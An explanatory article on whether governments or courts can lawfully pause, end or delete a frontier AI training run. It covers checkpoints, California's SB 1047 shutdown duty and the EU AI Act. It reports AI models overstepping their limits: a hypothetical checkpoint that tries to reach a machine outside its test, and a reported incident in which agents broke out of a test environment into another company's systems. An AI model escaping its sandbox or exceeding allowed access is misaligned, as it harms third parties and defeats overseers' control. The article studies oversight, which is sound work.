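# Legal authority to pause or halt a frontier AI training run

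## What it means to stop a training run

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available, able to write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and operate other software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on very large numbers of chips for weeks or months. Signs of danger can appear before training ends. For example, engineers may test a half-trained model and find that it can break into well-defended computer systems. The company may then decide to stop. Whether a government agency or a court could lawfully make it stop is a separate question. The popular phrase "kill switch" covers several different powers. Here, a "halt order" means any binding order from a public authority or court to stop a training run, temporarily or permanently. What such an order could require depends on how training works.

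### How developers train a model

A model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. The weights are numbers in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes how training sets a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. A language model usually has to predict the next fragment of text, and when it gets this wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make it slightly more accurate. Pre-training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but does not yet behave like an assistant.

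In post-training, developers refine the base model by training it further on selected examples (fine-tuning) and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks while an algorithm rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Developers usually alternate between this work and testing until the model meets their specifications. For legal and engineering purposes, a training run is the continuous computation that produces a model's weights, including both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

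During pre-training the model only processes data, but during reinforcement learning it acts, and may run code or use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counts the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs among its riskiest work, because they can combine a capable model with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A run can therefore do harm before the developer has a finished model to release or withhold.

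### Checkpoints and resumption

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training so that they can resume the run or test the model. A full checkpoint contains the weights and, according to *MoFa* (2025), an engineering paper on pre-training performance, the states of the optimizer and the random number generators. The optimizer's state is a running record of recent adjustments, which governs the next ones. With all of this restored, the run can continue from the point where the developer saved it.

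Engineers routinely stop training runs because hardware fails. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes interruptions that range from the crash of a single chip to the loss of a whole cluster. Meta's Llama 3 run finished despite more than 400 interruptions over 54 days of training, based on the average of one every three hours reported in *GoCkpt* (2025).

A lighter kind of checkpoint saves only the weights. In the set-up that *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes, it takes up an eighth of the space of a full checkpoint, and the developer can restart from it with a fresh optimizer. In the paper's example, engineers save the weights every 1,000 steps, so if a run goes wrong after step 10,000, they can go back to that step and try again. A regulator's order could therefore let a run continue from a point before the trouble began,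 perhaps with different data. An order to delete "the model" would have to cover the earlier copies as well.

A reinforcement learning run is harder to resume. One group of machines updates the weights while another generates the model's attempts, and the two may be at different points when the run stops. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that recovery has to coordinate both groups, and that restoring the weight-updating machines after a failure also requires a record of which data the run had already used. The survey describes one system that can resume on a cluster with a different number of chips, which would help a developer that had to use its machines for other work during a long halt.

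Most of this engineering deals with recovering from breakdowns as fast as possible. It shows that a stop need not destroy the work already done, but it provides much less evidence about the effects of a halt of several months, such as idle chips, dispersed staff and lost ground against competitors. The nearest real case is a voluntary pause reported in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), after which the company restarted a large reinforcement learning run on 28 August.

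### Four acts that "stop" can mean

Pausing a run means halting the computation, keeping the checkpoint and expecting to resume. The legal equivalent is a hold order, which is a type of halt order that lasts until stated conditions are met, such as completing a second round of tests or improving security around the weights.

Ending a run looks the same in the data centre as pausing it. The chips stop and the checkpoint remains on disk, but the developer has decided not to resume or is prohibited from doing so. The financial difference is large. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a developer that never resumes loses most of the value of what it has spent on that run, unless it can use the half-trained model.

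Deleting the weights goes further, since nobody can resume training from a deleted checkpoint. It is the only act on this list that a court could not undo if the order turned out to be mistaken. Deletion may also be incomplete, because backups or stolen copies can survive. Developers also train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation), and deleting the larger model would not affect them.

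Barring release or internal use restricts what people may do with the model and can leave the computation alone. Internal use is a developer's own use of a model that it has not released, for instance to write code or to help design the next model. A company under such a bar could go on training a model that it may not yet use. The reverse also holds: a company under a bare order to pause training could put the latest checkpoint to work the same afternoon. (Reinforcement learning blurs the line, because the model has to run in order to learn. A ban on every kind of internal use would stop that stage too, unless the order made an exception.)

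Developers already treat these acts as separate. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reported that by late November 2026 Anthropic had, at different times, postponed the pre-training of its next model, the full internal deployment of a frontier model and the public release of new ones. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, instead combined two of these acts by defining "full shutdown" as ceasing both to train a model and to operate it.

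The action an authority needs to take depends on the risk it wants to address. If the model attacks outside systems during reinforcement learning, a pause ends the attack unless the model has already copied itself or planted software elsewhere. If the risk is theft of the model's weights, a pause does little, because the weights are just as easy to steal from an idle machine. If staff are using the partly trained model to speed up work on its successor, only a ban on internal use addresses the problem.

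### Five legal tools, and who holds each

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. A legal requirement to do so can take at least four forms, and developers can also do so voluntarily.

A duty to be able to stop requires the developer to build and maintain the means of shutting down. The legislature imposes the duty and a regulator or attorney general enforces it, but the developer still decides whether to stop unless another rule takes that decision away. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, lists four such capabilities: to stop inference (the running of a trained model), to end users' access, to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and to shut the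 technology down. The first three concern a model that is already running. The popular label "kill switch" combines separate tools, because the bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a notice on the website of the bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu.

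A licence is official permission from a licensing agency, without which training may not begin or continue. If the agency does nothing, the run does not go ahead, so the developer has to produce the evidence for allowing it. Much depends on which activity the licence covers. In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models in the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aviation, with compulsory technical testing. If such tests apply only to finished models, they come after the run is over. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his November outline includes risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models. Such an assessment works as a licence only if somebody has the power to refuse permission.

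Under an emergency power, a training run continues until an agency finds an imminent danger and orders a halt or restriction, with full review afterwards. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce. The power would cover a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An agency with such a power can act fast, but only if it learns of the danger in time. Unless the agency has a right to see test results or the developer has a duty to report them, it may have no reason to investigate.

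An injunction is a court order to do something or to refrain from doing it, and a party that disobeys can be punished for contempt. An attorney general, an agency, or a private party with enough at stake must bring the case and identify a legal rule that the training run breaks or is about to break. In the United States, a judge can grant temporary relief within days if the harm is imminent. The plaintiff's main difficulty is likely to be finding out about the checkpoint test in the first place.

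The developer's own promise is the only one of the five tools that anyone has visibly used on frontier runs for safety reasons in 2026. OpenAI has said that it will respond to unacceptable risk by measures that include "slowing or stopping our development or deployment". But the company that makes such a promise also interprets it, and can usually withdraw it. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of models that outran its ability to control them, then rolled the commitment back in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted. Nine months later it delayed its next pre-training run anyway, although no incident had prompted the delay, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). A public authority therefore cannot rely on a company to stop training unless a statute or a contract makes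 the company's promise enforceable.

### Why the moment matters

A checkpoint is a working model, though it may be clumsy. A developer can fine-tune a copy and use it inside the company while the main run continues. Anthropic's trial rule of November 2026 sets a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and applying it to research on better models. The rule makes sense only because internal use is valuable and could speed up the next round of development.

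Many legal duties begin only after training. Product law tends to apply once a product is sold or released, and in the European Union much depends on "placing on the market", which is when a provider first makes a model available in the Union. A half-trained model has no customers and may never have any. Some laws are broader. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI statute, defines catastrophic risk by reference to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, according to the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack. But this definition does not by itself give anyone the power to order a developer to stop development.

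Size thresholds raise a similar difficulty because a run crosses them only partway through. Legislators often identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used in training. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives examples of these thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations, whereas SB 1047 and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, both used 10^26. A law that counts only the operations already performed may therefore not apply on the day of a bad test, though it would have applied a few weeks later. Counting planned operations avoids this gap and is workable because developers can estimate the total before they start.

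It also matters which operations count as part of a training run. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that rules based on the scale of pre-training would fit badly once progress came from other sources. He thought that gains from larger pre-training runs might be running out. That now looks too strong. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that more compute in initial training still improves models, while a growing share of the gains comes from post-training. Caputo's legal point still holds, because a rule that leaves out reinforcement learning would miss a stage in which models gain much of their skill.

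Caputo's account of scaling suggests why it is not enough to assess the risk before a run begins and then leave the developer alone. Developers can forecast a model's general performance fairly well from the compute and data they put in, but models sometimes show particular abilities that nobody predicted. Some dangers will therefore become apparent only when somebody tests a checkpoint.

### A hypothetical run

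A hypothetical case makes the laws easier to compare. A large company with headquarters in California is training a frontier model in an American data centre. It plans to use a total of 2 × 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning, at a steady pace over 100 days, at a cost of well over $100 million. The data come mostly from the public web and include personal details of living people. The company intends to sell the finished model in the United States and the European Union but has released nothing yet.

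On day 30 the run has reached 6 × 10^25 operations, 30% of the total. It is past the EU's threshold of 10^25 and will not reach 10^26 until day 50. The company's safety team copies the latest checkpoint, fine-tunes the copy to follow instructions, and tests it on a simulated corporate network. In 6 of 20 attempts the model breaks in without human help by exploiting a software flaw the testers had not known about. In one of the six it also tries to reach a machine outside the limits of the test.

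The team has not repeated the experiment, and some members suspect a fault in the test environment. Nobody outside the company knows the result. Meanwhile, about 200 engineers are using another fine-tuned copy of the same checkpoint to write code, and the main run adds 2 × 10^24 operations a day.

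## A duty to be able to shut down: California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In 2024 California came close to requiring developers of frontier models to be able to stop their own training runs. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February, and both houses passed it at the end of August, the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, but its drafters had already had to decide what a developer should be able to stop and who could require it. The AI Kill Switch Act, the federal bill introduced in the House, takes up the same idea.

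The wording of SB 1047 changed a great deal. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August alone. Summaries from the spring and early summer therefore describe powers the final text lacks, and some of the best-known complaints about the shutdown clause concern language lawmakers later removed.

### What the developer had to be able to stop

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027 this meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, calculated at market prices for cloud computing. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute figures by regulation, but could not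 have changed the dollar figures.

A "full shutdown" of such a model had three parts. The developer had to cease all of the following:

- the training of a covered model;
- the operation of a covered model that the developer controls;
- the operation of all "covered model derivatives" that the developer controls, a term that includes unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

Training was a late addition to the definition of full shutdown. The text in print in early June defined it only as ceasing to operate a model and its copies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces that text with the committee's changes marked. The committee's amendments added training, but they defined full shutdown as ceasing "any" of the three activities, so a developer that could switch off its chatbot but not its training cluster might have claimed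 to comply. The final text replaced "any" with "all".

The definition did not require the developer to delete anything. It is less clear how much a company with several covered models would have had to shut down. Inside Global Tech, a blog by Covington lawyers, interpreted the duty as requiring the capability to shut down each covered model, which seems the more natural reading.

The bill required the developer to have this capability before initial training began and to be able to use it "promptly". It did not define "promptly" in minutes or hours, and it left the method to the developer. Stopping the training computation would have been easy, since engineers already do it whenever hardware fails. Finding and stopping every copy in use around the company would have been harder, particularly if teams had built their own tools on an early checkpoint.

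### Shutdown conditions in the developer's own words

The bill addressed the use of this shutdown capability indirectly, by also requiring the developer to adopt a written "safety and security protocol" before training. The protocol had to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown. It had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them, and it had to make compliance a condition of training the model. The developer had to implement the protocol as written and put senior staff in charge of compliance.

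Together, these provisions would have given legal force to a promise that developers otherwise make voluntarily. For example, a company's protocol might have committed it to stop training if a checkpoint could carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. If the company kept training after a test showed that ability, it would have broken California law as well as its own policy.

The weakness is that the developer chose the conditions, and could have set them so high that no plausible test result would meet them. A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of developers of similar models, which would have put some pressure on a company whose protocol was unusually weak. But the comparison would have done little if every company wrote a vague protocol. The developer could also have changed the conditions midway through a run. The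 bill required a procedure for modifying the protocol, and gave the developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and send it to the Attorney General. A company that expected a test to meet a condition could in principle have rewritten the condition first and disclosed the change afterwards, although it would have had to defend the revision as reasonable.

The bill also told developers to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, meaning physical or virtual systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. This risk did not exempt anyone from the shutdown duty. The concern makes sense for a model that a hospital network or an electricity company relies on. It would rarely have mattered for a half-trained model with no customers, unless the company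 had to shut down a released model at the same time.

### The second switch, at the data centre

Many developers rent their chips, so the bill placed a matching duty on computing cluster operators. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator needed written policies and procedures for identifying the customer, assessing whether it meant to train such a model, and keeping records. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate its models. In July 2024, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) listed this capability among the operators' main obligations.

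A switch at the data centre could stop a run even if the developer refused to stop it or had lost control of its systems. But the bill did not specify when an operator had to use it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March version, operators had to be able to shut down "in the event of an emergency". The final text omitted that phrase and included no other trigger. It also did not protect operators from breach-of-contract claims if they cut off a customer on suspicion. Without a court order, a cautious operator would probably have left the machines running. The penalties for lacking the capability were small for this industry: up to $50,000 for a first violation, up to $100,000 for later ones, and no more than $10 million in total for related violations.

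### No official could order a stop

The final bill did not allow any agency to halt a training run on its own. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations and guidance. The Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds, written binding rules for audits and issued guidance on preventing critical harms. Neither body could have ordered a developer to do anything about a particular run. The Assembly privacy committee stressed this limit in June, writing that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI".

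Earlier drafts placed stricter controls on the start of training. Under the March version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, and certify that decision under penalty of perjury. If it could not exclude that possibility, it had to adopt safeguards, including what the Senate analysis called a "kill switch". It also could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

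Even that rule was not a licensing requirement, because the developer made the judgement without needing official approval. The rule also may not have strictly bound developers. The Assembly committee, discussing a parallel rule on releasing models, consulted a dictionary and concluded that a duty to "refrain" arguably only required developers to try their best. The committee made the release rule a flat prohibition but deleted the training rule.

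The California Chamber of Commerce had a good argument against any such decision before training. It said that requiring the answer first puts a developer in a "catch-22", because the developer has to train a model in order to test it. The committee agreed and removed the advance determination. The argument is much weaker against a halt midway through training, because by then a checkpoint exists and somebody can test it. But lawmakers did not replace the rule with one for danger discovered during training.

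The final text still prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything not exclusively related to training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This expressly exempted training. The final text was stricter than earlier versions on internal use, however. The June amendments had prohibited using a dangerous model only "commercially or publicly", which would have allowed a company to use one internally.

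Lawmakers also removed a provision on emergencies. The draft before the Assembly committee directed a new Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on which AI events were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. The guidance would have prepared officials to use existing emergency powers without adding new ones. The final bill left existing legal powers unchanged.

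### What the Attorney General could ask a court to do

The state's Attorney General would have had to sue to enforce the bill. Under the March and June versions, an Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that somebody was violating the law could ask a court for a temporary or permanent injunction, a full shutdown, or the deletion of the model and its weights. Each remedy also required a showing of harm or of "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, an undated page by the bill's supporters, similarly described enforcement as a response to severe harm or to negligence that posed an imminent threat.

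By mid-July the remedies had changed a little. The law firm Orrick (2024) reported that the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner could seek penalties and damages and, "in special cases", order the modification, shutdown or deletion of models that developers controlled. In the June and August texts, the court issues such orders, though Orrick's wording can suggest that the officials would.

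The final version no longer mentioned shutdown or deletion as remedies. It allowed the Attorney General to bring a civil action for any violation and to seek "injunctive or declaratory relief", damages, and any other relief the court thought appropriate. The requirement of harm or imminent risk remained but now applied to civil penalties against developers. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* likewise says that fines for most violations required harm or an imminent threat, while courts could "also" order a developer to modify or cease its behaviour.

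For a run in progress, this was probably a stronger tool than the earlier list of remedies. Under the March version, a state lawyer who found a company training a model without any means of shutting down would have had to show that danger was already imminent. Under the final version, lacking a shutdown capability was itself a violation, and the lawyer could have asked a judge to stop the run until the company added one. The judge would still have applied the general test for an injunction and might have refused or ordered something milder. Deletion was less certain than before, since the Attorney General would have had to argue for it under the catch-all clause.

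Fines would have been a poor substitute, because a company that expected the finished model to earn billions might have preferred to pay them. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a run that used $150 million of computing power, those maximums would have been $15 million and $45 million.

### The fear of liability for copies out of reach

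The loudest argument over the shutdown clause concerned "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, modify and run them. Developers cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) objected that the bill would make developers build shutdown capabilities into their models and might hold them liable for uses they could not control. It thought that the person who intends the harm should be liable.

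The wording in early June gave some basis for this. It defined full shutdown to include every copy on machines in the custody of the developer or anyone operating a computing cluster, so it could have covered someone else's copy running in a commercial data centre. The drafters had tried to exempt open models through an exception for standard licences that the parties had not individually negotiated. CalChamber found the exception hard to interpret and insufficient.

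The Assembly committee amended the definition to limit the duty over derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" and to let the developer build the shutdown capability into the hardware instead of the model itself. "The open source community can rest easy," the committee wrote, because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The final text applied the same limit to the covered model, making clear that the duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control.

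The amendments answered the complaint about an impossible duty to shut down, but only partly answered the complaint about liability. A developer still could not release weights if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill softened this by counting only harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled, and by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The section-by-section summary predicted that judges would often ask whether the wrongdoer could have done the same damage without the developer's help. An open-weight developer might still reasonably have worried about being sued over its decision to release.

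None of this matters much for stopping a training run. Unless someone steals or leaks a checkpoint, a half-trained model exists only on machines that the developer owns or rents, and the developer can stop all of them. If anything, the open-weight case is a reason to have the power to shut a model down during training, because a complete shutdown is impossible once the developer publishes the weights.

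### After the veto

California enacted a different frontier AI statute, SB 53, in 2025. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers development, but a power to stop a training run would have to come from another provision. Based on SB 1047 and its drafts, such a provision could require developers to have the means to shut down, hold them to conditions they have published, prohibit training above some level of risk, or let the attorney general seek an injunction when a developer breaches another duty in the law. It could also give an agency the power to order a halt itself, which SB 1047 did not do.

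New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 of 2026 reach a training run in progress only if they contain a provision of this kind. Duties to publish a safety plan or report an incident are not enough. An official may learn from these disclosures that a run has become dangerous, but needs some other law to act on the information. If Congress enacts federal pre-emption, it could displace state powers altogether.

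### The hypothetical run under SB 1047

If SB 1047 had become law and applied to the company in the hypothetical case, the company might argue on day 30 that it would have no covered model until day 50. The bill's definition refers to a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and the run would have used only 6 × 10^25 by day 30. The argument is weak because the bill imposed duties "before beginning to initially train a covered model", which would be meaningless if nobody could identify a covered model until halfway through the run. The planned total of 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of well over $100 million, should bring the company under the law from the first day.

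The company would therefore already have a shutdown capability and a protocol. The protocol would be the first thing to check. If it committed the company to stop when a checkpoint broke into a defended network without human help, 6 successes in 20 attempts would seem to meet the condition, and continuing to train would be a violation. If it required a repeated test, or evidence that the model could attack critical infrastructure, before stopping, the company could continue for now.

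The company might also have to report the result. The bill gave developers 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about any "artificial intelligence safety incident", counted from when they learned of it or had facts supporting a reasonable belief that it had happened. The run would add another 6 × 10^24 operations in that time. Such incidents included a model acting other than at a user's request, if the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. The attempt to reach a machine outside the limits of the test looks like such behaviour. But the company could argue that it did not have to report it, because some of the team suspect a fault in the test environment, and the simulated network belonged to an ordinary company, whereas the bill's definition of critical harm from cyberattacks concerned critical infrastructure.

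If the company kept quiet, a member of the safety team could go to the Attorney General. The bill prohibited retaliation against employees who had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law. This may have been the most useful provision on day 30, because the Attorney General could see the full protocol and audit reports on request but had no express right to see raw test results.

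The coding work would expose the company to more legal risk than the training. About 200 engineers are using a copy of the checkpoint to write software, which is hard to describe as exclusively related to training or evaluating that model. Before allowing this, the company would have to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not use the model this way if the risk was unreasonable. The company might try to rely on a gap in the drafting, because the final text, read literally, treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. But a coding tool would probably meet the definition anyway, because it is a copy combined with other software.

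The duty on data-centre operators might not apply. The bill defined a computing cluster as connected machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. The hypothetical run averages about 2.3 × 10^19 operations per second. Machines dedicated to it would meet the definition only if the run used less than roughly 23% of their theoretical capacity, or if they belonged to a larger network. If the company owns the data centre, the operator also has no customer to cut off.

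An Attorney General who learned of all this could go to court within days. The easiest order to justify would be one barring the engineers from using the model. To halt the run itself, the state would need to show that the company had ignored its own shutdown conditions, had no working way to stop the run, or had failed to take reasonable care over what it was producing. The evidence for a lack of reasonable care would be 20 attempts that nobody has repeated.

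## Powers over products: the EU AI Act and AI laws in other countries

Under SB 1047, only a judge could have ordered a company to stop. The European Union has gone further by giving its executive, the European Commission, direct power over frontier models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against the companies that make them. It can demand documents, test a model, require a company to reduce its risks, take the model off the European market and fine a company that refuses. But these are powers over products, and the Act largely does not apply to a model until somebody puts it on the market.

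No article of the Act expressly lets the Commission stop a training run. The Commission almost certainly cannot stop a company from training its first model. It has a better argument when the run builds on a model already on sale, but the developer would still have a fair chance of defeating that argument in court.

### What the Commission can demand

The strongest measures are in Article 93. In the consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may ask a provider to do any of the following "where necessary and appropriate":

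- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as technical documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- implement mitigation measures, if an official evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level;
- restrict the supply of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU.

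Training does not appear on the list. The Commission's best argument would rest on the phrase "mitigation measures", which the Act does not define. In ordinary language, pausing a run while engineers improve security mitigates a risk. A developer would reply that the drafters listed the drastic measures separately, that all of them concern the market, and that a general phrase should not be read to include a more drastic one. This reply seems right for an order to end a run, but it is less convincing against a short pause to make a particular repair.

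The first item on the list leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the Commission cannot use that item to tell a company to comply with them. It has to evaluate the model first, act against the model's sale, or seek a fine.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is responsible for evaluating them. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, it may evaluate a model when the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult a board of member state representatives. In July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settled how much access the Commission can demand. Evaluators may ask for access to the weights and the machines that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while they interact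 with it. They may have every level of access that the company's own employees have, and can require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what they tested. This access would be more than enough to examine a checkpoint, provided the checkpoint belongs to a model that the Commission may evaluate.

An evaluation may follow an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited to advise on the Act. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a simple majority of the members must agree, which means 31 votes if all 60 take part. The panel may rely on information it has gathered itself. But usually only people inside the company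 know the results of a checkpoint test, so the panel would probably need a tip from an employee. An alert gives the Commission a reason to investigate but imposes no restrictions.

A company that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine under the European Commission's *Article 101*, even if it was only negligent. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than SB 1047 would have allowed for a run like the hypothetical one.

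However, imposing a fine takes time. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and, under the July regulation, allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The hypothetical run would complete another 21% of its planned training in those 21 days. The sentence in Article 101 that creates the power to penalise companies refers only to fines. Another sentence, on how to calculate the amount, also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which typically grow each day until a company complies.

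### Interim orders

The July regulation also contains the nearest thing in EU law to a fast halt order for AI. Before opening proceedings for a fine, the Commission may order interim measures if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning evidence that appears at first look to show a breach. The regulation's one example is preventing a model from being made available on the market. The word "including" before the example allows for other measures, which could in principle include a pause in training.

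Using the regulation this way has two problems. First, the Commission has to identify a rule that the company seems to have broken, and a company that is only developing a model may not yet be subject to the relevant rules. Second, the regulation is subordinate to the AI Act. The Commission adopted it under provisions of the Act that let it set the procedure for evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that a procedural regulation cannot create a power to interrupt work that the Act does not cover. If the Commission ever tried to stop a run this way, the outcome would probably depend on that argument.

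### The exclusion for development

Article 2(8) is the main obstacle to using the EU AI Act to pause or halt a training run. Under it, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on models before they go on the market or into service, according to the copy on the *Article 2* page maintained by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit. Training a model is plainly development. The exclusion has no size limit, so it covers a run of 10^26 operations as well as a student project.

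A developer could not lose this protection merely because it planned to make money. Recital 25, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act also reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives "product-oriented" research, testing and development the same protection before release. Article 2(6) separately excludes models that exist solely for scientific research. In Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, the definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A half-trained model may therefore not legally count as a general-purpose AI model.

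The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Developers also still have to obey other EU law, so a data protection authority may be able to act over personal data used in training. Article 2(3) leaves national security to the member states, so a state could pass a law to halt a run on its own territory for national security reasons.

This last exception became important in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in an internal cyber test broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing the broadcaster Euronews, reported that experts thought the Act did not apply to such an incident if it happened before the model's release. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act could apply if a model escaped and the escape affected the EU market.

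The official's position fits the text of the Act badly, though it is attractive as policy because a test that damages a stranger's computers is no longer a private matter. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An accidental break-out is hard to fit into that definition. Even if a court accepted the official's view, the Act would begin to apply only after the model had got out, which is too late for a halt meant to prevent the escape.

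### The argument for reaching into training

Other parts of the Act imply that the Commission has a role before a model's release. *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk "or it becomes known that it will be met". A company usually knows before training starts that a frontier model will cross the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidance on enforcement, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, tells companies to notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models.

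The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, place the beginning of a model's lifecycle "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted by PPC Land. A provider's safety duties extend over the model's lifecycle, so the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk might start on the first day of pre-training. If so, a company that kept training after an alarming test result without doing anything about it would be breaking the Act, and the Commission would have the infringement it needs for interim measures.

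The Code of Practice comes closest to a rule about stopping. Independent experts drafted it to help companies show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), treats model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". Under the first commitment, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, signatories adopt a written framework for keeping systemic risks at a level they judge acceptable. They also run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can tie to training compute or stages of development. Under the fourth commitment, a signatory goes ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must first take measures to make them acceptable.

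Read literally, this commits a signatory to halt development when a checkpoint test shows an unacceptable risk. Its weakness, like that of SB 1047's safety protocol, is that the company decides what counts as acceptable. The Code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign. Breaking the commitment does not automatically violate the Act, but the Commission could treat it as evidence that the company neglected its legal duties. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

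The notification rule is the strongest evidence that the Act applies during development despite the exclusion, because it is in the Act itself and must have some effect. But a duty to tell the Commission about a model is much less than a duty to stop training it on the Commission's orders. Lawmakers plausibly wanted the Commission to know about a powerful model in advance so that it could be ready on the day of release. The guidelines are weaker evidence, because they express the Commission's opinion, which does not bind the EU's courts and cannot repeal an exclusion that the legislature enacted. A court could reconcile the texts by holding that a provider's duties begin when it releases a model, and that the provider must then show that it dealt with risks from the start of pre-training onwards. On that reading, a company that had ignored a bad checkpoint test would face the consequences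 at release.

### A first model that the company never releases

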